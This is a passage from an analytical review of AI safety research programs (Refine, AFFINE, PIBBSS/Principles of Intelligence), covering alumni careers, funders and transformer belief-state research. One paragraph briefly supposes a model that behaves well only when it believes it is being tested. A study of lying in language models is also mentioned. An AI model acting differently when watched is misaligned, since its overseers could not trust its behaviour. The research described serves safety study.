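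Shimi had also used an easier standard, that each participant should finish with a research bet promising enough to fund. Refine may have met that standard for two of its five participants, who had bets of their own. Another commenter in 2024 proposed asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. The researchers would consider how participants generated and discarded ideas and whether they avoided the hard parts. They could at least assess this after three months, though they might favor people who thought as they did.

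The anonymous critique of Conjecture adds little here, because it gives Refine only two sentences and relies on Shimi's own account to conclude that the program hadn't achieved its goals. Its main complaint was that the company's research was poor, and readers' debate over that complaint applies to Refine as well. One reader objected that Conjecture was pursuing a hits-based strategy, in which most attempts fail and a few successes make up for the rest, so outsiders should judge its methods rather than its early results. Another replied that anyone making this argument has to explain why they expect a hit.

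The results were disappointing, and Shimi could point to specific faults in the method, so his case is stronger than the results alone would make it. Faults in advertising, selection and teaching are reasons to run a second cohort differently. They also make the first cohort a poorer test of the idea, because a badly run program would have failed even if the idea was sound. His argument about the target, however, is a reason to stop even if all five participants had succeeded.

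Fixing Refine's faults would have taken much more work, and Shimi thought he had something better to do with his time. That justifies his leaving, but it doesn't show that nobody else should have tried. When a reader asked him whether somebody should run a "Refine 2.0", he mainly described what other programs already covered.

### Later attempts at the same aim

The people who wanted to try again in 2024 mostly wanted to give researchers more time. One proposed that funders support a promising young person for three years without requiring a plan, with a review after the first year. The MATS side replied that this sounded like a PhD, which already offers three to five years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, freedom to choose a topic. The critics thought such supervisors were rare. One critic knew, at least slightly, roughly a dozen of the professors on a list of those open to AI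 safety students, and expected only one or two to welcome truly exploratory work. PhD students also need publications, which favor questions they can answer quickly.

There were also doubts about long stipends, because people with money but no mentor, colleagues or useful feedback may spend three years getting nowhere, which is close to the problem Refine was meant to solve. The commenter who thought Refine was too short added that a much longer program would need very capable organizers, since participants could lose years if it was worse for them than working alone. Another commenter was willing to help design such a program and write grant applications if somebody else led it.

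The 2026 AFFINE seminar, by contrast, was shorter than Refine and required no research output. Its organizers had a similar complaint to Shimi's, that researchers get funding and status for work others can easily understand, so newcomers drift towards the problems that are easiest to make progress on. Another reason for the seminar, less pressing in 2022, was that AI systems were getting very good at well-specified problems in mathematics and programming, so the organizers expected finding the right questions to be the scarcest skill.

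The organizers told participants that nobody would judge their output, but at first the participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. Eventually the organizers told them to do ambitious theory and avoid anything empirical. An app helped participants find someone who could explain a topic, and mentors including Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, one of Refine's outside reviewers, gave talks or individual advice. Some participants wanted to work on governance or public communication. The organizers first saw this as a flaw but later decided to keep it, because these participants found the seminar more useful than governance events.

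Several of AFFINE's planned changes resemble the ones Shimi listed. The organizers plan to start the next seminar with the hard problems and the weaknesses of existing models, and to include workshops where people practice proposing solutions and breaking them. They seem not to have copied him, so the similarity is decent evidence that both programs had found a real weakness in their teaching. But AFFINE didn't count new agendas, so its results can't be compared with those of Refine, which produced none. The organizers hoped to hold another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and to start a fellowship for longer work, which would be closer to what the commenters had asked for in 2024.

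### What the five participants did next

Shimi's forecast that most participants would contribute to the field has held up well. Each of the five went on to do further work in AI safety:

- **Chin Ze Shen** moved into standards and risk management. In 2024 he helped write a catalogue of risks and safeguards for people drafting standards for general-purpose AI, which fits his background in industrial safety.
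- **Paul Bricman** worked on testing models for dangerous knowledge. In 2023 he proposed benchmarks that store the correct answers only in scrambled form, so that evaluators can check a model's answers without publishing instructions for, say, bioterrorism.
- **Tamsin Leake** founded Orthogonal in 2023, a small organization that continued the search for a formal goal that an AI system could safely pursue.
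- **Linda Linsefors** helped run AI Safety Camp and was a mentor at AFFINE.
- **Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel** helped found Timaeus in 2023, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to the question of what networks learn in training.

"Relevant contributions" is a much easier standard than the original target, and at least two of the five would probably have met it without Refine. The strongest candidate for a new approach is Timaeus. It started with $143,000 from individual grantmakers, including Evan Hubinger, another of Refine's reviewers. It later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest grant for AI safety. The size of the grant doesn't show that the theory will solve alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel was also the only one of Timaeus's several founders who had been through Refine.

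In 2024 he co-wrote a paper with Adam Shai, a neuroscientist by training and his favorite collaborator during Refine, and three others. The paper used ideas from physics to predict what a transformer represents internally. Nobody could have predicted this in November 2022 from a list of posts he would never write.

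## A later transfer from physics: belief states inside transformers

Gietelink Oldenziel's 2024 paper with Adam Shai is a good test of PIBBSS's founding claim, because its prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong. Shai's closest collaborator, Paul Riechers, had a doctorate in theoretical physics, according to MATS. Shai first described the experiment on LessWrong on 16 April 2024, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) published a paper with the same title soon afterwards. The post and the paper are both about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

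### What an observer has to keep track of

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study how well anyone can predict a chaotic system. The version Shai used starts from a process with hidden states. At each step the process emits a symbol and may change state, and an observer sees only the symbols. Even an observer who knows exactly how the process works has to infer which state it is in. Shai and Riechers call the observer's probabilities for the possible states a belief state.

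Suppose a process has two hidden states and emits either A or B, with these probabilities:

| Current state | A, then state 1 | A, then state 2 | B, then state 1 | B, then state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

After seeing a symbol *x*, the observer updates the belief state *η* with this formula:

*η*′ = *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here *η* is a row of probabilities, one for each state. *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the part of the table for symbol *x*, and **1** is a column of ones. The bottom of the fraction is the sum of the entries on the top, so the new probabilities sum to 1.

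An observer who starts with no idea of the state has the belief (0.5, 0.5). If the first symbol is A, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 for state 2. Dividing both by their sum gives (0.8, 0.2). If the next symbol is B, the same calculation gives 0.10 and 0.22, and the belief becomes about (0.31, 0.69).

In this process, an observer can work out the chance that the next symbol is A from the belief state, and vice versa. In some other processes, different belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai's post uses one that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen nothing, one who has seen 10 and one who has seen 01 all give the next digit a 50% chance of being 1. But they give the digit after that a 50%, 75% and 0% chance of being 1, respectively. An observer who remembered only the next-digit prediction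 would soon make avoidable mistakes. The theory therefore suggests that a network trained only to predict the next symbol should still keep track of the whole belief state.

With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For many processes, the beliefs that all possible sequences lead to form a fractal when plotted. Each new symbol squeezes the whole set of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next symbol does the same to that copy.

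### Looking for the pattern in a network

The main experiment used Mess3, a process that Sarah Marzen, one of the paper's authors, had defined earlier with the physicist James Crutchfield. Mess3 has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the symbol associated with its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

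The team trained a small transformer with four layers to predict the next symbol, using 64 new sequences at each of a million training steps. It could look back over at most ten symbols and never received any information about the hidden states. At each position in a sequence, such a network carries a list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The team recorded the numbers after the last layer for every possible input. They also calculated what an ideal observer would believe after seeing the same symbols, and then used ordinary linear regression to find the best map from one to the other:

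*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

The 64 activations are *a*, the three probabilities are *b*, and the regression finds the *W* and *c* that minimize the squared error. A map like this can rotate, stretch and flatten the activations, but it can't bend them. The result looked very much like the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs can find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and it worked about as well. They also shuffled the belief states so that each belonged to the wrong input. The regression then sent every point to the middle of the triangle, as it should when there is no pattern to find. They also repeated the analysis at earlier stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually.

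### What readers objected to

One reader of the post told others to be less excited, because the fractal seemed to come mostly from how Shai had drawn the data. Shai replied that the picture was a flat projection of the activations with no further processing, and the reader withdrew the objection.

Another reader made the better point that in Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol predictions carry the same information. If *p* is the probability of being in the state associated with A, the chance that the next symbol is A is about 0.114 + 0.659*p*. A network that predicts well has to produce those chances, so finding the fractal in its activations doesn't show that it keeps track of anything more. The finding still isn't trivial, since a transformer turns its activations into probabilities with a nonlinear formula and could have arranged the activations differently. But the Mess3 experiment can't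 support the post's most interesting claim, that transformers retain more information than they need to predict the next symbol.

The paper's second process is a stronger test of that claim. It emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-digit predictions. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched the distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). The map only worked when the team combined the activations from all the layers, because no single layer held the whole pattern. This is compatible with the theory, which doesn't say where in the network the information should be, but combining layers also gives the regression more numbers to work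 with.

### Whether the network uses its beliefs

Being able to read a belief state from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A reader asked Shai what would happen if someone changed the representation, and he said his team hadn't tried this.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did try this, on transformers trained to predict two simulated agents that respond to each other. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that would fit a different history. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way from no effect to a fully successful edit. The method didn't work well on some other processes. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that in early layers of a language model, beliefs were easy to decode but replacing the activations failed to steer the output. A good fit is therefore a reason to try an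 intervention but can't replace one.

The network's internal representations also don't exactly match the theory's. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that simple transformers form intermediate fractals related to, but different from, an ideal observer's. They traced the difference to how a transformer has to compute its updates. An ideal observer can revise one belief after each symbol, but a transformer has to combine information from many positions in a fixed number of layers.

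Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the Mess3 experiment at Oxford with much longer training. In 16 networks trained ten times as long as the original, the representations kept getting closer to the ideal beliefs as the predictions improved. In a single network trained 100 times as long, the match eventually got slightly worse and then began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't calculate the ideal beliefs exactly, so it may settle on an approximation. Farrugia-Roberts found only a correlation between better representations and better predictions, but the rerun confirms the original pattern outside Shai's team.

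### From toy processes to language models

The original paper used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Language models use more than 50,000 symbols, and a belief state for all the hidden causes of ordinary text would need far more dimensions than any network has. If the theory applies to language models at all, they must compress the belief state somehow.

Shai and Riechers founded a research organization, Simplex, in 2024 to develop this work. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a Simplex paper by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, suggests how the compression might work. The team trained transformers on five small processes at once, with each symbol encoding one output from each process. Separate beliefs about the five processes take two numbers each, or 10 in total, while a single belief covering every combination of their states takes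 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions behaved similarly.

The researchers then added noise that linked the processes, so that separate beliefs about each process no longer held all the useful information. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training. This is good evidence that transformers tend to divide a problem into parts, at least at first. But the researchers had built the data from separate parts, and nobody knows how far ordinary text divides up this way. The researchers call it "plausible" that the result extends to larger models.

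In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open language models strings of letters such as F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of the processes, so the models had probably never seen those in training. Each string was 20,000 letters long, and the models usually needed the first 5,000 to 10,000 to learn the process. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Inserting an appropriate belief state kept the models' predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

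This is the best evidence so far that the theory applies beyond networks built to test it, but the team chose processes that the models could predict well. Even so, the model they examined most closely typically predicted only as accurately as a simple method that looks at the last three to five letters. The beliefs inside the model seem to have been more accurate than the predictions it produced from them.

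The experiment also provides little evidence about what language models do with normal text, where nobody knows the true hidden process. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tried to find belief states in such text, with support from Simplex. He searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and selected 13 candidates. A group passed the main test if a position within the shape predicted the model's next words better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 passed, compared with none of three randomly assembled groups, although according to a table caption in the paper, one random group passed.

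Three random groups are too few for a useful comparison. Five of the 16 groups passed, and even if random groups were as likely to pass as real ones, all three would fail about 29% of the time. Levinson also tried to steer the model's writing by moving its activations towards a corner of the shape, but most real groups did no better than the random ones. One group, apparently related to whether a text is in the first, second or third person, did well on both tests. But it passed the first test only near the corners, where a single feature should be enough, and failed in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs ought to matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

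### What it could do for safety

None of these experiments detected or corrected an alignment failure. Shai hoped the theory could eventually give precise meanings to ideas such as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. For example, if researchers could read a model's belief about whether it is being tested, they would know when to distrust its good behavior. Simplex also promised rigorous safety benchmarks and a science of what AI systems can do in its funding appeal on Manifund.

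Researchers recognized the beliefs in Mess3 because they had already calculated what to look for. They can't do the same calculation for a conversation with a user who may be running a test, because nobody can write down the process that generates it. Someone could build a simplified version of that process, train a small model on it and learn how the model represents its belief about whether the user is running a test, but would then have to show that a large model represents it in the same way. It would help if models represented separate beliefs separately, because researchers could then look for one belief without first understanding the whole model.

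### What PIBBSS and Refine contributed

Shai began the project with a Lightspeed Grant and continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate, a position separate from the summer fellowship. In his post, he recommends PIBBSS wholeheartedly but doesn't say how much money it provided. The paper lists PIBBSS as an affiliation for Shai and for another author, Lucas Teixeira, so PIBBSS contributed at least a colleague as well as a place to work. In June 2024, PIBBSS also hosted a hackathon on computational mechanics with Simplex and Apart, a group that runs AI safety research events. One entrant built a transformer by hand that predicted the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. This was useful because it showed that perfect prediction doesn't require the linear pattern found in trained networks.

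PIBBSS's support continued into the next project. The full version of Piotrowski's paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), thanks five organizations for community and financial support, including PIBBSS and MATS. Riechers had been a MATS scholar during part of the original work. By August 2025, Simplex was also a grantee of the Astera Institute (Mahalingam, *Understanding intelligence*, 2025). With so many supporters, it is hard to say what would have happened without PIBBSS, but the program probably made the work easier when Shai had a promising result and no organization of his own.

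Gietelink Oldenziel was the paper's only author who had participated in Refine. He and Shai were already collaborating during Refine, so their connection didn't come from the affiliate position, but there is no evidence that the experiment began at Refine.

### Why this transfer was easier

In 2022, PIBBSS's fellows found prosaic alignment the hardest area for transfer, partly because they had to invent the correspondences between their own fields and machine learning. Shai's team hardly had this problem, because computational mechanics is about predicting sequences, and developers first train language models to predict sequences. The theory's symbols correspond to the training data and its observer to the network, so the team could apply the theory directly instead of arguing from an analogy.

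The team also had the expertise that many of the 2022 fellows lacked. Riechers and Marzen knew the physics, and others knew how to train and examine networks. This supports PIBBSS's idea that people from different fields can divide the work of transfer. It also fits the organizers' finding that someone on a prosaic project needs to know a good deal of machine learning. This case doesn't tell us how often such attempts succeed, since people are more likely to remember a result like the fractal than a failed attempt.

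Ammann had expected to learn as much from differences as from similarities, and this case supports her. The theory describes an observer with no limits on computation, but a transformer has many. Piotrowski's team asked where that difference would show up, and in doing so learned how attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, builds a belief state.

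## PIBBSS after 2022: cohorts, careers and funders' judgments

After 2022, the organizers of PIBBSS created affiliate positions like Shai's for researchers who already had a promising idea and needed more than a summer to work on it. They also changed the fellowship, mainly because the first fellows had published so little. Most of the evidence on how well these changes worked comes from PIBBSS itself.

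### More structure and more experienced fellows

Ammann and Dušan Nešić ran the second fellowship from June to September 2023. Each fellow now had to write three reports explaining what they wanted to find out, how the answer might reduce AI risk and how the project might fail. The summer ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. In 2024 PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel to lead the fellowship and moved it to LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in London.

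| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12, one of them part-time |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Working together in person | Optional | Six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Public symposium | No | Yes | Yes |

The organizers described all 18 projects from 2023, and only one fellow had submitted no written work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, studied how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. He proposed strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless, along with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, tested whether groups of language models have abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that would meet several requirements from decision theory. He found one that met many of them but lacked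 some important properties.

This was a big improvement on 2022, when the retrospective didn't link to any of the fellows' research. The organizers partly credited the reports. But the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, and most had or were finishing a doctorate. People at that stage are better at completing projects, so it's hard to say how much the reports helped.

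The organizers had less success with machine learning. They had planned to teach more of it after 2022, but the clearest change was in who took part. They paired senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers and admitted some fellows who already ran experiments. By 2024, more projects dealt with current AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's activity into separate features. He found that some features tend to appear together, although researchers had often treated them as independent.

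Even so, the organizers listed technical support for experiments among the things to improve in 2024. A fellow from the year before had concluded that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over to AI one-to-one, and that some may be useless for interpretability. PIBBSS had the same difficulty with its prosaic projects in 2022.

PIBBSS also continued to have trouble with the social sciences. Weil was an exception in 2023, when most fellows studied natural systems. In 2024 the clearest example of social science work was Aron Vallinder's project, which applied ideas about cultural evolution to cooperation among language models. For 2025, PIBBSS added a track on cooperation in AI systems, which might appeal to economists and political scientists.

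Mentors were still positive in 2024. Six of the eight who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine thought it at least somewhat likely that they would want to mentor again. These results are good, but no better than the mentors' answers in 2022 would suggest. PIBBSS didn't publish a new estimate of how many fellows had made interesting progress. It wrote a longer internal report in 2023 and offered funders a fuller one in 2024. Although outsiders can read much more of the research than they could in 2022, they can't tell whether the success rate has risen.

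PIBBSS canceled its closing retreat in 2024 for lack of money, and the organizers later decided that a proper ending was more valuable than they had realized. They also wanted a closer cohort and more help for fellows after the program, which matters if the aim is to change careers.

### Six months or more for independent researchers

In their 2022 retrospective, the organizers suggested a longer program for independent researchers, which they launched in January 2024. PIBBSS hoped the program's affiliates would publish important results, join existing research groups or found new ones. Principles of Intelligence now advertises 6 to 12 months of support at $6,000 to $10,000 a month, at least twice the original fellowship's stipend.

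Affiliates work on their own agendas, as Refine's participants were meant to, but PIBBSS chooses people who have already done excellent research and gives them more time. This avoids two of the problems that led Shimi to close Refine, but it makes the program less useful for finding out whether newcomers can learn to be original. The program is also very small, with five affiliates when PIBBSS advertised the 2024 fellowship and three technical researchers in six-month programs a year later.

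Shai, who founded Simplex with Riechers, is the clearest success. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, became an affiliate and co-wrote a study of lying in language models that was accepted by a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Fernando Rosas, another affiliate, had already published more than 125 papers, many of them on complex systems. In a testimonial for PIBBSS, he said he had no idea how to start the AI research he wanted to do until he attended one of its retreats.

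### New leaders and a new name

Ammann stepped down in mid-2024 to work on Safeguarded AI, a British government research program, but stayed on PIBBSS's board. Lucas Teixeira took charge of research and Nešić of operations. Teixeira had worked at Conjecture and helped run Refine. Gietelink Oldenziel, a former Refine participant, joined the board. Two people from Refine were thus helping to lead the program that Shimi had hoped would fill part of the gap.

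By January 2026 the organization had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and kept PIBBSS as the name of the fellowship. It worked with Iliad, a group that promotes applied mathematics for alignment, to create a six-week residency in London for researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. The residency has since developed into two programs. PIBBSS also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, for work on the theory behind interpretability.

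The fellowship returned to London from June to September 2026. PrincInt's first winter cohort, of about 20 fellows, is due to meet in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) offered them $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight, and planned a closing retreat. The call for applications again listed political theory and the humanities among the relevant fields.

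### What happened to the fellows of 2022

When Hubinger recommended funding the first fellowship, he worried that people would work on alignment for a summer and then leave. Four years is long enough to start checking whether they did, but public evidence covers very few of the 20 fellows.

Daniel Herrmann, who worked on the dynamical model of agency, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In his testimonial for Principles of Intelligence, he writes that the people he met and the experiences he had as a fellow still influence his work, and that the program helped him see how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety. He was already a doctoral student in a closely related subject, so the fellowship probably changed his philosophical work more than his career path.

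Jan Hendrik Kirchner made a larger move, from neuroscience to alignment research at Anthropic. He doesn't say in his testimonial which year he took part. He was a mentor by 2023, so if he was ever a fellow, it was almost certainly in 2022. However, he published his guide to AI safety for neuroscientists in June 2022, just as the fellowship was beginning, so he may well have made the move without it.

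A third case is a paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, which PIBBSS traces to the 2022 fellowship. It appeared in 2024 at CogSci, a cognitive science conference, and is about how a learning system could adjust its own motivation as it develops. It probably came out of the project on how brains shape their own rewards, which the organizers had praised without describing.

These cases show that the program had a lasting influence on at least some people, but not how common this was, because an organization naturally features alumni who are doing well and speak warmly of it. PrincInt could largely answer this by listing what each 2022 fellow does now and how much of that work concerns AI risk.

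PrincInt's best-known career figure is also weak evidence that the program changed people's careers. According to PIBBSS (2026), more than 73 alumni have since worked for governments, universities or AI safety labs, or done research independently. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows, and a cohort of about 20 in 2025 would bring the total to roughly 70. The figure therefore appears to include nearly everyone who took part, whether or not they changed careers. Since most fellows came from universities, many would presumably have had academic jobs anyway.

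The evidence from later cohorts is also self-reported, but it is a little stronger because it describes specific changes. Weil credits the program with giving him his start in AI safety and is now also a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. Agustín Martinez Suñé, a 2024 fellow, moved from a computer science doctorate to a postdoctoral position at Oxford, and PIBBSS describes the offer as a direct result of the fellowship.

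### Kidd's reasons for a small grant

In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, a website where people with grant budgets fund projects in public. PIBBSS had asked for $3 million, or $1.2 million for a bare-bones version. It estimated that $20,000 paid for about a month, so Kidd's grant covered a little over five weeks. He chose the minimum so that other donors would have time to consider the project.

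In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd wrote that PIBBSS mainly supported basic research with a low chance of success, which could still be critical in scenarios he considered less likely. For example, early AI systems might be unable to help solve alignment, or AI might improve explosively. Basic research would also matter more if advanced AI took longer to arrive than he expected. If PIBBSS had been the only program in the field, he would have preferred the mix at MATS, where about half the research was applied. But AI companies and MATS already supported a lot of applied work, so he thought it made sense for PIBBSS to specialize in what they neglected.

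He also wanted the field to have more "connectors", people who link theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. He thought connectors needed 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS offered ten weeks with a possible four-month extension. This argument supports the two-year positions in Toronto most, then the affiliate program, and then the fellowship, which is barely longer than MATS.

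Kidd cited Shai, Soto and Weil as evidence that PIBBSS could do this. Two were fellows in 2023 and one was an affiliate. None was a fellow in 2022, which suggests that the first cohort hadn't yet produced anything that stood out to a sympathetic funder.

His main reservation was that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this might attract money, but that the field needed a place for "weird ideas". He hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows, and urged it to publish its methods and ask for criticism. He also doubted that his grant would make much difference, given the organization's budget and record.

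### How close to keep to current AI systems

Ammann replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the research produced in the first two years. The 2023 retrospective, which she had helped write, was more positive and described the organizers as considerably more excited about the research than they had been in 2022. She had seen many interesting theories come to nothing because nobody could test them or tell which question to pursue next. She still wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious theory, but with some way for researchers to check it against real systems.

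She thought that about 10–15% of fellows should do experimental machine learning, and would start to worry above 20%. A mentor who worked on interpretability suggested 10–20%, and argued that theorists and experimenters learned from each other at the retreats. The mentor also thought PIBBSS would accept people whom other programs might reject. A program that selects very strictly for competence may get less variety, because few applicants are both exceptionally competent and unusual.

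Teixeira accepted that PIBBSS had changed but saw this as an update to the founding idea. In their view, today's AI systems are stand-ins for the more powerful ones researchers worry about, just as brains and ecosystems are, and researchers can learn from all of them as long as they remember the differences. Teixeira preferred ideas that researchers could quickly test on current systems, but didn't want to limit the whole program to their own taste.

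The 2024 projects suggest Kidd had noticed a real change. By a rough count, 8 of the 12 were about language models or how neural networks learn. But only Clarke's was clearly the sort of interpretability research Kidd had in mind. Others applied ideas from cultural evolution, neuroscience or geometry to AI systems, which is close to what PIBBSS set out to do. The organizers wanted more variety in later cohorts, so his warning was reasonable even if PIBBSS hadn't become an interpretability program.

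Asked about selection, Nešić said that board members, alumni, mentors and others who knew PIBBSS well read the applications and judged research proposals, after which the organizers held interviews and matched applicants with mentors. This doesn't explain how PIBBSS decides which unusual ideas are worth a summer's work, which is the harder part. Clem agreed that PIBBSS wasn't very good at seeking public feedback and wanted people outside AI safety to be involved as well.

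### What larger funders did

Large funders' decisions about PIBBSS in 2025 ran counter to Kidd's view, the year before, that they were moving away from basic research. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had earlier given the fellowship $239,000. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, a grant database entry, records a further $1,686,290 from the same funder in May 2025.

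Jaan Tallinn also gave PIBBSS $20,000 plus $994,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*. The larger sum included a matching pledge, so part of it may have depended on other donations. Together the two funders committed up to $2.7 million, close to the $3 million PIBBSS had asked for.

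The funders made these grants independently and had other uses for the money, so the grants are better evidence than testimonials. But they aren't evaluations of the research. Open Philanthropy's description of its 2025 grants states the fellowship's purpose without assessing earlier results. Open Philanthropy also lists the grants under "capacity building", so it may have valued the fellowship mainly as a way to bring academics into the field, which a funder could support while expecting most of the projects to fail.

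Kidd's explanation is more detailed than either funder's public record, but he admitted he didn't know how to evaluate such speculative research and preferred to defer to experts. He counted PIBBSS among those experts, so his assessment is less independent than it looks. Gavin Leech, who also donated, wrote that impressive new people in AI safety quite often turned out to have come through PIBBSS. He disclosed that he had once volunteered on its admissions team.

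### Basic research when time may be short

PIBBSS took seriously the possibility of superintelligent AI within roughly 3 to 15 years. If it arrives at the early end of that range, a theory that takes a decade to mature will be worth very little. The case for funding such a theory depends on how likely it is to succeed, whether it will be ready in time, whether developers will use it, and whether someone else would do the work otherwise.

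Suppose a basic project has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, it has a 50% chance of doing so in time, and then a 20% chance that developers use the result. Its chance of helping is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1%. An applied project might have a 36% chance of helping, but if someone else is 95% likely to do it anyway, paying for it adds only 1.8 percentage points. If nobody else would do the basic project, it is the better choice as long as its result would be about twice as valuable as the applied project's. If its chance of finishing in time falls to 10%, its result would have to be nine times as valuable.

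A commenter named James questioned the assumption that developers would use the result. He thought alignment is much easier if AI improves slowly, and that all the prominent approaches therefore rely on slow improvement. Even if agent foundations researchers made real progress on the harder case of fast improvement, he thought developers would probably go ahead with the easier methods. They might change course if someone produced convincing evidence that AI was about to improve very fast, or if the theorists found a method that worked better in both cases. He considered both unlikely, though he added that the work might still be worth doing.

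Kidd replied that the speed of improvement mattered less to his decision than how soon advanced AI would arrive. He thought agent foundations would be especially useful in two situations. In the first, progress stalls and people have time to design reliable systems from first principles. In the second, developers build AI systems that can do alignment research, governments halt work on anything more powerful, and those systems try to solve the rest of the problem. People would then need some theory of their own to judge the answers.

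The second situation seems more plausible now than it did in 2024, because AI agents have since beaten human researchers at reducing well-defined alignment failures. Their success is also a reason to put less human effort into such problems and more into questions nobody yet knows how to define. But the benefit would still depend on a pause long enough for people to use the theory, a political condition PIBBSS can't do much about.

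Shai's successful project took about two years to get from small test networks to existing language models, which is fast for a theory borrowed from physics, though it has no practical use in safety yet. Ammann pointed out that the work was already relatively mature when PIBBSS began to support it.

She thought PIBBSS could contribute most at an earlier stage, when an idea is still too vague to convince funders or other researchers. Since then, Coefficient Giving's grant to Timaeus has shown that a theoretical approach can attract a lot of money once it has results and an organization behind it. It is much harder to fund someone who has neither, even at the roughly $30,000 that PIBBSS estimated one more fellow would cost. Even with only a few years left, a small part of the field's money seems well spent on such people, provided they can test their ideas within months.
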